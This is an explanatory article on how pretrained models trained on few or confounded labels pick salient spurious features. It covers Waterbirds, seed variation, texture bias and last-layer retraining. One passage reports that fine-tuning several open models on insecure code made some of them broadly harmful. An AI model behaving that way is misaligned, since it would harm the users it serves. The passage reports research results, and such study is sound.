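# Why training on few labels can pick a salient spurious feature instead of the intended concept

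## What does it mean for a few labels to fit more than one concept?

In supervised machine learning, a person labels some examples, and a model learns from them a rule for labelling the rest. A small set of labels usually fits more than one rule. A pretrained model, which has already learned from a large body of other data, tends to use whichever fitting feature it already encodes most prominently, which may not be the one the labeller meant. For example, if someone labels a few dozen photographs by the kind of bird in them, and one kind appears mostly on lakes, the model can learn to detect lakes instead of that kind of bird.

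If a training set contains only red squares labelled 1 and blue circles labelled 0, it doesn't determine the label of a blue square, because the labels could depend on either shape or colour. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, use this example to introduce *task ambiguity*, their term for training data that don't specify what the user wants on every possible input.

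If the labeller wants the model to learn shape, then shape is the *intended concept*. Colour is a *spurious feature*, a property that goes with the label in the training data but does not define the concept. Two shapes and two colours make four combinations, but the labelled examples cover only two of them, with each shape appearing in a different colour.

| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| **Square** | 1 | no label |
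| **Circle** | no label | 0 |

Four rules fit these labels. The first gives a 1 to anything square, the second to anything red, the third only to things that are both, and the fourth to anything that is red, square or both. A thousand more red squares would not rule out any of them, because all four already label red squares correctly.

Blue squares and red circles are *conflict cases*, inputs on which the intended concept and the spurious feature call for different labels. A training set without any is *fully confounded*. A conflict case that appears in the training set with the label the intended concept gives it is a *counterexample*. One blue square with the label 1 eliminates the colour rule and the red-and-square rule. A red circle with the label 0 also eliminates the red-or-square rule, which leaves only the shape rule. Labelling more red squares and blue circles can't eliminate any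 of these rules. Without both counterexamples, the training set is *underspecified*, meaning that it leaves more than one rule equally acceptable. Active learning, in which the model's uncertainty determines which examples a person labels next, is one way to look for counterexamples.

### How many concepts fit by accident

Someone had to leave out red circles and blue squares on purpose to create the example of red squares and blue circles. With few labels, combinations like these can also be missing by chance, and a simple count shows how often this happens.

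Take $k$ yes-or-no features that have nothing to do with the label, such as whether a photograph has a visible horizon or whether its file name has an even number of letters. Let each feature hold for half of all inputs, independently of the label. On one labelled example such a feature matches the label with probability 1/2, and on $n$ independent examples it matches every time with probability $1/2^n$. The expected number of features that match all the labels is then

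$$\frac{k}{2^n}.$$

With 1,000 features and 5 labels, the expected number of irrelevant features that fit the labels perfectly is about 31 (1,000/32). With 10 labels it is about one, and with 20 about a thousandth. For $k$ features, it takes roughly $\log_2 k$ labels to bring the expected number below one, which is 10 labels for a thousand features and 20 for a million. Accidental matches are therefore a problem of very small training sets, and a modest number of extra labels fixes it.

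The formula is a rough guide to the scale of the problem. Many real features are rare, which lowers the count. A feature that holds for one input in ten matches two positive and two negative labels with probability 0.1² × 0.9², or 0.8%, compared with 6.25% for a balanced one. But a classifier can use a feature that is absent exactly where the label is 1 just as well as one that is present there, which doubles the count, and a model can also combine features.

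### Why some matches never go away

A correlation with a cause behind it persists as the number of labels grows. Suppose a feature agrees with the label on a share $p$ of the population that supplies the training examples. It matches all $n$ randomly drawn examples with probability $p^n$. For $p = 0.95$, that is 77% with 5 labels, 60% with 10 and 36% with 20. Larger samples are more likely to include disagreements, but the rate of agreement stays near 95%, whereas for an unrelated feature it falls towards 50%. If $p = 1$, no number of labels from the same source will separate the feature from the concept.

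Such correlations are common in ordinary data. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) mentions the tench, a freshwater fish. The tench has its own category in ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs, and most of the pictures in that category also show the fisherman holding the fish. People photograph tench when they catch them, so a bigger collection would mostly have added more pictures with fishermen in them.

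Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, retrieved 20,394 photographs of skin lesions from a public archive. Of the 17,881 benign lesions, 8,349 have a coloured patch on the skin nearby, while none of the 2,513 malignant lesions does. The rule "a patch means benign" is therefore correct for every image with a patch. Le and colleagues had to add patches to 539 malignant images to find out how a model would classify them.

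The same problem occurs in text datasets such as MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The people who wrote the sentences often created contradictions by adding a negation word such as "never" or "nobody". In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained on 206,175 of these pairs. According to group counts from Kirichenko and colleagues, 76% of the pairs with a negation word in the second sentence are contradictions, compared with a third of all pairs. Having this many labels doesn't weaken the correlation, but it does provide counterexamples, including 1,521 pairs in which the second sentence contains a negation word and still follows from the first.

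### Pretrained models and ordinary training

Models in this field usually start from a *pretrained model*, a neural network whose weights (its adjustable numbers) come from earlier training on a large general dataset. The network turns each input $x$ into a vector of activations, called the input's *representation* $\varphi(x)$. In a ResNet-50, the image network used in many of the experiments, the vector just before the output has 2,048 entries. The last layer is linear. It multiplies each entry by a weight, then adds the results and a constant $b$ to get a score $w \cdot \varphi(x) + b$, which decides the label.

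A representation encodes many features, and how prominently it encodes a feature is that feature's *salience*. Researchers measure salience in several ways that can disagree, including how much the feature changes the activations, how easily a simple classifier can decode it, and how fast a network learns it.

A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on a model's fixed activations, usually to test whether they encode some feature. If the probe can predict the feature with high accuracy, the feature is *linearly decodable*. *Fine-tuning* changes the pretrained model's weights. *Last-layer retraining* fits a new final linear layer and keeps the rest of the trained network fixed, usually using data where the spurious correlation is absent.

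A linear classifier of this kind, with 2,048 input numbers, can reproduce any yes-or-no labelling of up to 2,049 images, provided their vectors are in general position. It can therefore produce all 32 possible labellings of five images, and infinitely many weight vectors produce each one.

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average error on the training set small. Its technical name is *empirical risk minimisation*, or ERM, and Sagawa and colleagues define it in the standard way. For a loss $\ell$ that measures how wrong the model with weights $\theta$ is on one example, training seeks

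$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)).$$

The intended concept enters this formula only through the labels $y_i$. On a fully confounded training set, a shape rule and a colour rule make the same predictions, so they have the same average loss. Where counterexamples exist, each has weight $1/n$, like every other example, so a model can misclassify a few of them and raise the average loss only slightly.

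### The Waterbirds benchmark

Much of the evidence on spurious features comes from one dataset, Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues built to have a known spurious feature. They began with CUB, a collection of bird photographs labeled by species, with a pixel-level outline of each bird. They labeled seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, gulls, puffins and mallards, as "waterbirds" and every other species as "landbirds". They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a background from Places, a collection of scene photographs. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests.

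In the training set, 95% of waterbirds have a water background and 95% of landbirds have a land background. In the validation set (used to choose training settings) and the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on water and land. The supplement to *ExMap* (2024), a paper on finding groups like these bird and background combinations without group labels, lists the full counts.

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
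|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| **Total** | **4,795** | **1,199** | **5,794** |

This is the two-by-two grid again, with bird type in place of shape and background in place of colour, except that the off-diagonal cells are sparse instead of empty.

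These numbers are sometimes assigned to the wrong birds. Kirichenko and colleagues describe the data as having 3,498 waterbirds on water and 1,057 landbirds on land, and *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) has the same swap in a table. The mistake is easy to miss because the correlation is 95% either way. But the original dataset paper identifies the smallest group as 56 waterbirds on land, which the swapped version makes 56 landbirds on water. Tamkin and colleagues also put landbirds at 77% of the training set, which matches 3,498 landbirds on land plus 184 on water, or 76.8% of 4,795. Roder and Schweighofer (2026) assign the sizes correctly in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*. The error seems to be only in the description, since Kirichenko and colleagues ran their benchmark experiments on the standard dataset.

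The usual score on Waterbirds is *worst-group accuracy*: compute the accuracy separately for each of the four groups and report the lowest. The reason is easy to see from a rule that looks only at the background. It gets both majority groups entirely right and both minority groups entirely wrong. Sagawa and colleagues compute average accuracy by weighting each test group by its share of the training set, and on that measure the background rule scores 95%, which sounds like a good bird classifier. Its worst-group accuracy is 0%. Even a rule that ignores the picture and always answers "landbird" would get 77% on the weighted average. (Roder and Schweighofer use the plain, unweighted test accuracy instead, on which the background rule gets 50%, so two papers' "average accuracy" on Waterbirds may be different quantities.)

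### How good a stand-in it is

Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, far more than five labels or the tens or hundreds of examples that, as Tamkin and colleagues note, people now use to adapt pretrained models. Its results bear on few-label training by analogy. Waterbirds tests what a model does with one strong, systematic correlation. It has little to do with the accidental matches in the counting argument, because 4,795 labels would have eliminated nearly all of them.

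The training set contains 240 counterexamples, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land, so bird type and background are not fully confounded. A rule based only on the background gets all 240 wrong, so strictly speaking the labels favour the bird over the background. But they don't rule out a hybrid rule that uses the background and memorises the 240 images as exceptions. A large network has enough capacity to do this, and the ordinarily trained network of Sagawa and colleagues classified every training image correctly but reached only 60.0% accuracy in its worst test group.

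The validation set also makes Waterbirds easier than problems in practice. It contains 599 conflict cases, more than twice as many as the training set, and researchers commonly use it to choose settings such as how long to train. Somebody with only twenty labels doesn't have those extra cases to tune on. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that they balanced the validation set to make their comparison of methods more stable, and they expect tuning to be harder and noisier with a skewed one.

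Two changes bring the benchmark closer to the few-label case. The first is to remove the counterexamples. Kirichenko and colleagues made a version with a 100% correlation by discarding both minority groups, and Roder and Schweighofer also trained on the majority groups alone. The remaining 4,555 images have the same structure as the red squares and blue circles, but there are many more of them.

A small sample can also leave out every counterexample. Background matches bird type in 95% of the Waterbirds training images, but in about 36% of random samples of twenty, it matches in every image, so the labels fit either concept. About 79% of such samples contain no waterbird on land, and it takes around 60 draws to have an even chance of seeing one.

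## When several concepts fit the labels, is the choice between them arbitrary?

Twenty labelled photographs may fit both "waterbird" and "water background", but a model trained on them will still give some answer for a waterbird in a forest. To find out whether chance decides that answer, researchers train the same model on the same data many times, changing only the *random seed*. This number fixes the random numbers used in training, which set the starting values of any new weights and the order of the training examples.

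In some experiments the runs come out very differently. In others, almost every run learns the same feature, although the labels don't favour it.

### Equal test scores, different models

The best-known evidence of variation comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on *held-out* data, meaning examples from the same source as the training set but not used in training.

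Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $D$ that a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate

$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}.$$

Early case counts therefore determine only this difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 with 10 infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a rate of 0.45 with 4 days. But under the standard equations, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 12% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on their starting guess for $D$.

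A large neural network has too many equally good parameter settings to list, so researchers sampled some by retraining with different random seeds. They checked that the resulting models had nearly equal held-out scores, then ran *stress tests*, which measure a particular behaviour that the held-out data don't cover. If stress-test scores vary much more than held-out scores, and the held-out scores don't predict them, the training procedure doesn't determine that behaviour.

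One of their cases was a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, in photographs of the retina. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network ten times, changing only the random initialisation. The models' scores were similar on 3,712 held-out images but varied more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training set. This difference in variation was statistically significant even after allowing for the noisier scores that small test sets give (p = 0.007). Two of the models also gave risk estimates that were similarly reliable for the four familiar camera types but clearly differed in reliability for the new type.

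In another case, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained five copies of the large version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They fine-tuned each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are, a task with about 5,700 training pairs. The ratings of all 100 models correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. For the stress test, they measured how much closer each model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking", and did the same for other occupations. The correlation between these differences and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so all the models had picked up the association between gender and occupation, but some relied on it far more than others. Accuracy on the main task only weakly predicted how much a model relied on it (rank correlation 0.21).

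### A hundred fine-tunings of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had already done a similar experiment on sentence pairs. They fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT 100 times on the full MultiNLI training set of about 393,000 pairs. All the runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the new classifier and the order of the examples.

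In MultiNLI, a second sentence that reuses the words of the first often follows from the first. McCoy and colleagues tested the models on HANS, a collection of sentence pairs that includes cases where this pattern fails. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although both sentences use the same words. The table gives accuracy across the 100 runs. Guessing would score 50% on the HANS rows.

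| Test | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out pairs | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| HANS, misleading word overlap (all five types) | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Misleading prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Misleading passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The runs varied widely, but if each had picked between grammar and word overlap by a fair coin toss, the mean would have been near 50%, not 28%. On passives, the runs hardly differed. Given "The student was stopped by the doctor", all 100 models nearly always wrongly accepted that the student stopped the doctor.

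The runs that did well on the misleading word-overlap pairs also seem to have found a different kind of solution. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up in which Juneja and colleagues grouped the 100 models by whether a path of low loss connects their weights. The two groups were essentially the same as those from sorting the models by accuracy on the misleading pairs, which suggests that the weaker models weren't just at an earlier stage of learning the same rule.

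### When almost every run makes the same choice

The standard example of a systematic preference is texture over shape in image networks. In most photographs of cats, both the outline and the fur indicate a cat, so a network trained on ImageNet could use either. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated the two with a *cue-conflict test*. They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make pictures such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 of these images, covering 16 categories, and counted how often a network's answer matched the shape ($n_s$) or the texture ($n_t$). Ignoring all other answers, the shape score is

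$$\frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}.$$

People had a shape score of 95.9%. The four networks scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16), so all of them leaned towards texture. The preference depends on the training data as well as the architecture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. When they trained a ResNet-50 on these pictures, its shape score rose to 81%. Kirichenko and colleagues later shifted this preference by retraining only the last layer.

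More recent work disputes how far the test's results apply to ordinary photographs. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that style transfer covers the background with the texture too, which gives texture an advantage. They removed one cue at a time instead. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into a fine grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that the test's score is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how well a network recognises either cue. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same score as one that gets 80% and 20%.

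These are good reasons to doubt that ImageNet networks mostly ignore shape. But a network can rely on shape in normal images and still follow texture when the two disagree, and Burgert and colleagues themselves distinguish relying on a feature from preferring it in a conflict. When labels are ambiguous, that preference determines which rule the model follows.

Geirhos and colleagues compared architectures but not repeated runs. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, compared both, using training sets in which several cues each predicted the label perfectly. In their simple drawings, the cues were colour, shape, size and orientation. They trained three architectures from ten random initialisations each, then tested them on drawings in which the cues no longer went together. All three architectures relied far more on colour than on the other cues, with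 near-perfect accuracy when the test labels followed colour, and the results varied little between initialisations. When colour was not among the predictive cues, the networks relied mainly on size. On photographs of faces, they relied more on ethnicity than on gender or age, though this preference was weaker.

### What makes runs agree or differ

When several rules fit the labels, the model's *inductive bias* determines which one it learns. This bias is the tendency of the model's architecture, pretrained weights and training procedure to produce one fitting rule instead of another. The result varies from run to run only where the bias is weak.

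A toy model makes this concrete. Suppose training favours feature A over feature B by a margin $m$, and the seed adds a normally distributed disturbance with standard deviation $\sigma$. The share of runs that learn A is then

$$\Pr(\text{A wins}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With no margin, half the runs learn A. A margin of one standard deviation raises this to 84%, two to 98% and three to 99.9%. Luck matters mainly in near-ties, for example between two features that a language model encodes about equally prominently. (Real runs can also learn a mixture, as the BERT models did with gender.)

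Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, came close to varying the margin directly. They trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions. Every training example fit both the correct English rule, which moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, and a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb instead. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct question begins with "Does", but the first-auxiliary rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

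The question examples stayed ambiguous throughout, but the other sentences, which the model only had to copy, varied. When none of the copied sentences had a clause in the middle, as the unicorn sentence does, none of the 50 seeds learned the correct rule. When all of them had one, most runs learned it. In some mixtures (50,000 questions and 50,000 copied sentences), the runs that stabilized split between 0% and 100% accuracy on the conflict cases, and other runs kept oscillating. Every model scored 100% on ordinary held-out questions.

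So the same ambiguous questions can lead all runs to learn the same rule or lead them to split, depending on what else is in the training data. But even data that strongly favours one rule doesn't always make every run learn it. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) repeated the task with 80 seeds per setting and found that some runs learned the first-verb rule even when all the copied sentences favoured the correct one.

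The number of runs limits how precisely an experiment can estimate how often training picks a given feature. If ten out of ten runs learn the same feature, the true rate could still be as low as 74% (at 95% confidence). With fifty out of fifty, that lower bound rises to 94%.

### Fine-tuning runs of recent language models

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which used three seeds, notes that experiments with 100 runs are rare for larger models because of the cost. The evidence since 2025 is therefore more limited, but it also shows both patterns.

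With small training sets, even ordinary test scores can depend on the random seed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports accuracy over five seeds on standard language tasks. Its variances correspond to standard deviations of 3.6 percentage points on COPA, which has 400 training examples, and about 0.3 points on QQP, which has more than 360,000. Dataset size is a likely reason for the difference, although the tasks also differ in other ways.

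Seeds can also change the size of an effect without changing its direction. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), fine-tuning increased a model's harmfulness score in every case. The score varied most across five seeds for a small Llama model, from 0.73 to 0.82.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on 5,400 examples of code with security flaws. These examples fit both a narrow lesson, to write insecure code, and a broad one, to behave harmfully in general. Earlier researchers had seen the broad behavior in GPT-4o. Two of the 12 models became broadly harmful with both random seeds, three with only one, and seven with neither.

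The three split results support only tentative conclusions. One run of Llama-3.1-70B counts as unaffected with a gap of 0.99 on a ten-point scale, while a run of Qwen3-235B counts as affected with a gap of 1.02, because only the second gap was statistically significant. Two seeds are also very few, since a model that became harmful in half of its runs would do so with both seeds a quarter of the time. The result for DeepSeek-V3.1, with gaps of 3.06 and 4.42, is much clearer.

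Agreement also does not show that the task was well specified. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) makes this point about prompts. It gave coding models incomplete task descriptions and sampled ten programs for each. Depending on the model and benchmark version, all ten programs behaved identically on 50.3% to 73.0% of the incomplete tasks from MBPP, a set of short programming problems. The experiments compared repeated answers from one model rather than repeated training runs, but in both cases a strong preference can produce agreement that looks like the result of a clear instruction.

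### Why held-out accuracy reveals neither problem

Held-out examples come from the same source as the training set, so they contain the same correlation. Let $f$ be a rule that uses the intended concept and $g$ one that uses the spurious feature, and suppose the two agree on a share $p$ of inputs from that source. Their accuracies can differ only because of the conflict cases, so

$$|\text{acc}(f) - \text{acc}(g)| \le 1 - p.$$

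In a fully confounded source, $p = 1$, so the intended concept and the spurious feature give the same held-out accuracy, however large the held-out set. With $p = 0.95$, as in Waterbirds, their accuracies differ by at most five percentage points, and ordinary errors can hide that difference. A model that recognises birds but misclassifies 5% of every group scores 95% on held-out data, the same as a rule that uses only the background.

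This is why the 100 BERT models of McCoy and colleagues looked interchangeable. When D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with the larger BERT, the rank correlation between ordinary held-out accuracy and accuracy on HANS was only 0.07, so picking the run with the best held-out accuracy would have been little better than picking at random. Held-out accuracy doesn't reveal a systematic preference either. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), networks trained on images with a highly predictive texture did well on held-out images with the same texture cue but often failed when texture and object disagreed.

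Training several models can show that they learned different concepts, provided there are inputs, labelled or not, on which they disagree. But if every model has learned the background, they will all call a waterbird in a forest a landbird, and finding the error requires a correctly labelled example in which the bird and background conflict.

Held-out testing sometimes favours the spurious feature. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. A doctor may know things about the patient that the photograph doesn't show, so the ink can carry extra information about the diagnosis. A classifier that uses the ink can then score higher on held-out data than one that uses only the skin, and anyone who selects models by that score will choose the classifier that uses the ink.

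## Did the model represent the intended concept all along?

A network that misclassifies a waterbird in a forest as a landbird may never have learned what waterbirds look like, or its representation may encode the bird well while its last layer gives more weight to the forest. Retraining the last layer can correct the weighting, but it can't add a feature that the representation lacks.

On the standard image benchmarks, most of the evidence suggests that the model represents the intended concept but gives it too little weight. On Waterbirds, networks that misclassify most images in their worst group still encode bird type well enough for a new linear layer to classify it, largely because ImageNet pretraining had already supplied the feature. Small networks trained from scratch sometimes never learn the intended concept. The experiments showing that the concept is linearly decodable also use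 labels that a small confounded training set doesn't contain.

### How last-layer retraining works

Kirichenko and colleagues call their version of last-layer retraining deep feature reweighting. On Waterbirds it works as follows.

1. Train an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 in the ordinary way on the 4,795 training images.
2. Discard its last layer, pass the validation images through the rest of the network, and save the 2,048 activations for each image. Rescale each activation to have mean zero and standard deviation one.
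3. Build a group-balanced set by keeping every image from the smallest group and drawing the same number at random from each of the others.
4. Fit a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, to this balanced set.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random balanced sets and average the resulting weights.

The logistic regression has an *L1 penalty*, which charges for the absolute size of every weight. With labels $y_i = \pm 1$ and rescaled activations $z_i$ for $m$ images, it minimises

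$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\!\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot z_i + b)}\right) + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{2048} |w_j|.$$

The penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, so the classifier ignores the corresponding activations. Some restriction like this is necessary because the activations far outnumber the images. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7% instead of 92.9%. Kirichenko and colleagues chose the penalty strength $\lambda$ by fitting the classifier on half of the validation set and measuring worst-group accuracy on the other half.

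They put the size of the balanced Waterbirds set at about 500 images. The exact number is 532, because each of the two waterbird groups has 133 validation images and a balanced set takes 133 from each of the four groups. But averaging over ten sets uses more labels. Every set contains the same 266 waterbirds with a new draw of 266 landbirds, and ten draws will together include more than 95% of the 933 landbirds in the validation set. The final classifier therefore depends on nearly all 1,199 validation images, and someone has to label both the bird and the background in each one.

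### Removing the background

A simpler experiment had already suggested that the networks encode the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations, then tested them on normal images and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training images | Normal test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
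| 50% correlation | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% correlation | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% correlation | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained with a 100% correlation never saw a counterexample. It misclassified most of its worst group on normal images, but when the background was removed, it recognised birds almost as well as a network trained only on birds against grey backgrounds.

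The scores that the networks compute help to explain this. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's score for a normal image is roughly the score for the bird alone plus the score for the background alone:

$$s_{\text{image}} \approx s_{\text{bird}} + s_{\text{background}}.$$

Suppose that positive scores mean "waterbird", and that a gull adds 2 to the score while a forest subtracts 3. The total is −1, so the network outputs "landbird". Without the forest, the total is +2, and the network outputs "waterbird".

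Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, so that networks had to identify the background and bird type was the spurious feature. At a 100% correlation, every image has the same label in both tasks, so the training problem is the same and only the correct answers on the test set differ. Worst-group accuracy was 36.1% for backgrounds, close to the 38.4% for birds.

Together these two numbers show that the networks didn't only follow the background. On a conflict case, an answer that matches the bird can't also match the background. If the training runs for the two tasks behaved alike, the networks' answers matched the bird on 38% to 64% of the images in each conflict group. Full confounding seems to have produced a mixture of the bird and background rules here.

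### Results on the benchmarks

Kirichenko and colleagues applied last-layer retraining to ResNet-50 on two image datasets and BERT on two text datasets. The task in CelebA is to predict whether the person in a photograph has blond hair, and only 1% of the images show blond men. The task in CivilComments is to predict whether an online comment is toxic, and toxicity correlates with mentions of groups such as women or Muslims. The averages below weight each group by its share of the training data, except on CivilComments, whose groups overlap.

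| Dataset | Training labels | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | about 163,000 | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | about 269,000 | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Average accuracy fell because the spurious feature helps on data that contain the correlation. For comparison, group DRO, which trains the whole network to reduce the loss of whichever group is doing worst, reached worst-group accuracies of 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9%, but it needs group labels for the entire training set.

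The useful features must have come from the earlier training, because the balanced images alone couldn't have taught a network to recognise birds. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained every layer from scratch on the balanced Waterbirds data, worst-group accuracy was 35.6%, compared with 93.1% when they retrained only the last layer.

The method had a smaller effect on the preference for texture over shape. Retraining the last layer of an ImageNet network on Geirhos and colleagues' repainted pictures raised its shape score from 21.4% to 34.0%, only about a fifth of the increase from training the whole network on the same pictures. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.0% to 65.1%. The original representation evidently encoded some usable shape information, but a new linear layer couldn't make the network rely mainly on shape.

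### What improves the features

Last-layer retraining uses the same procedure on any network, so researchers can also use it to compare the quality of different representations. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) did this on six datasets, including satellite images and chest X-rays.

Group DRO is one of several training methods designed to resist spurious correlations. On Waterbirds, it reached 90.6% worst-group accuracy, against 68.8% for ordinary training. After the last layer of each network was retrained, ordinary training scored 91.1% and group DRO 90.0%. Across all six datasets, none of these methods beat ordinary training by more than one or two points once the last layer was retrained. Group DRO had mostly found better weights for features that ordinary training also learns.

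The choice of pretrained model mattered much more. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA, and those with higher ordinary accuracy also tended to have higher worst-group accuracy after retraining. The best was a large ConvNext, a newer kind of convolutional network, pretrained on a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 categories. Its worst-group accuracy was 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA.

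Strong regularisation, which restricts training to discourage overfitting, did little to improve the features. On most datasets, networks trained without *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, had features about as good as those trained with it. Randomly altering the training images helped slightly in some cases and hurt in others. On Waterbirds, erasing a random rectangle from each image made the features worse, perhaps because a rectangle can hide a whole bird more easily than a whole background.

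### How much came from ImageNet?

These results show what the networks encoded at the end of training, but not when they learned it. Kirichenko and colleagues varied the two sources of features, ImageNet and the benchmark itself, and retrained the last layer on balanced data each time. The worst-group accuracies were as follows.

| Where the features came from | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
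| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| Benchmark training set only | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet, then benchmark training set | 92.9% | 88.3% |

On Waterbirds, nearly all of the usable information about birds came from ImageNet. A network that had never seen a Waterbirds training image did almost as well as one trained on all 4,795, while a network trained only on Waterbirds did little better than guessing. Izmailov and colleagues found that Waterbirds training helped the large ConvNext even less, raising its score from 94.0% to 94.3%. They note that the larger version of ImageNet includes many of the same bird types as categories, and conclude that Waterbirds shouldn't be a main test of feature learning.

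So on Waterbirds the network did represent the intended concept all along, in the sense that the concept was decodable before training on any Waterbirds labels. This makes the result more relevant to training a pretrained model on a few labels, where most features also exist before the labels, but weaker evidence that a network can learn the intended concept *from* confounded data.

CelebA is better evidence for that. ImageNet features alone gave 73.1%, and training on the skewed hair-colour data raised this to 88.3%. Even without ImageNet, CelebA training produced features that gave 85.0%.

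In a stricter test, Kirichenko and colleagues removed the minority groups from the data used to train the features. The resulting networks had a worst-group accuracy of 31.9% on Waterbirds and 21.7% on CelebA. They then retrained the last layer on balanced subsets of the full training data. The smallest of the four Waterbirds groups has 56 images, so each Waterbirds subset had 224. Worst-group accuracy rose to 89.9% on Waterbirds and 89.0% on CelebA.

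Removing blond men from CelebA doesn't fully confound hair colour with gender, so the CelebA figure is less striking than it looks. Women without blond hair make up 44% of the original dataset, and all of them are counterexamples to the rule "women are blond". The remaining labels can't distinguish "blond" from "blond and female", but the network still has to learn something about hair to fit them. On Waterbirds, removing both minority groups does produce full confounding. But the resulting 89.9% is only about a point above what ImageNet features alone achieve (with a different balanced set), so the confounded training may have added very little.

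### Networks that don't learn the harder feature

Without pretraining, an easy feature can stop a network from learning a harder one. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, showed this with 32-entry lists of zeros and ones. One half of each list contained an easy feature that a single linear layer could compute. The other half contained a hard feature, whether exactly one of two particular entries was a 1, which a network with several layers can compute but a single linear layer can't.

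They trained small five-layer networks on 256 examples. The hard feature matched 90% of the labels in every condition, while the easy feature matched between 50% and 100%, depending on the condition. When the easy feature was uninformative, the networks learned the hard one. When the easy feature matched 80% of the labels, the networks relied on it instead, even though the hard feature was still the better predictor.

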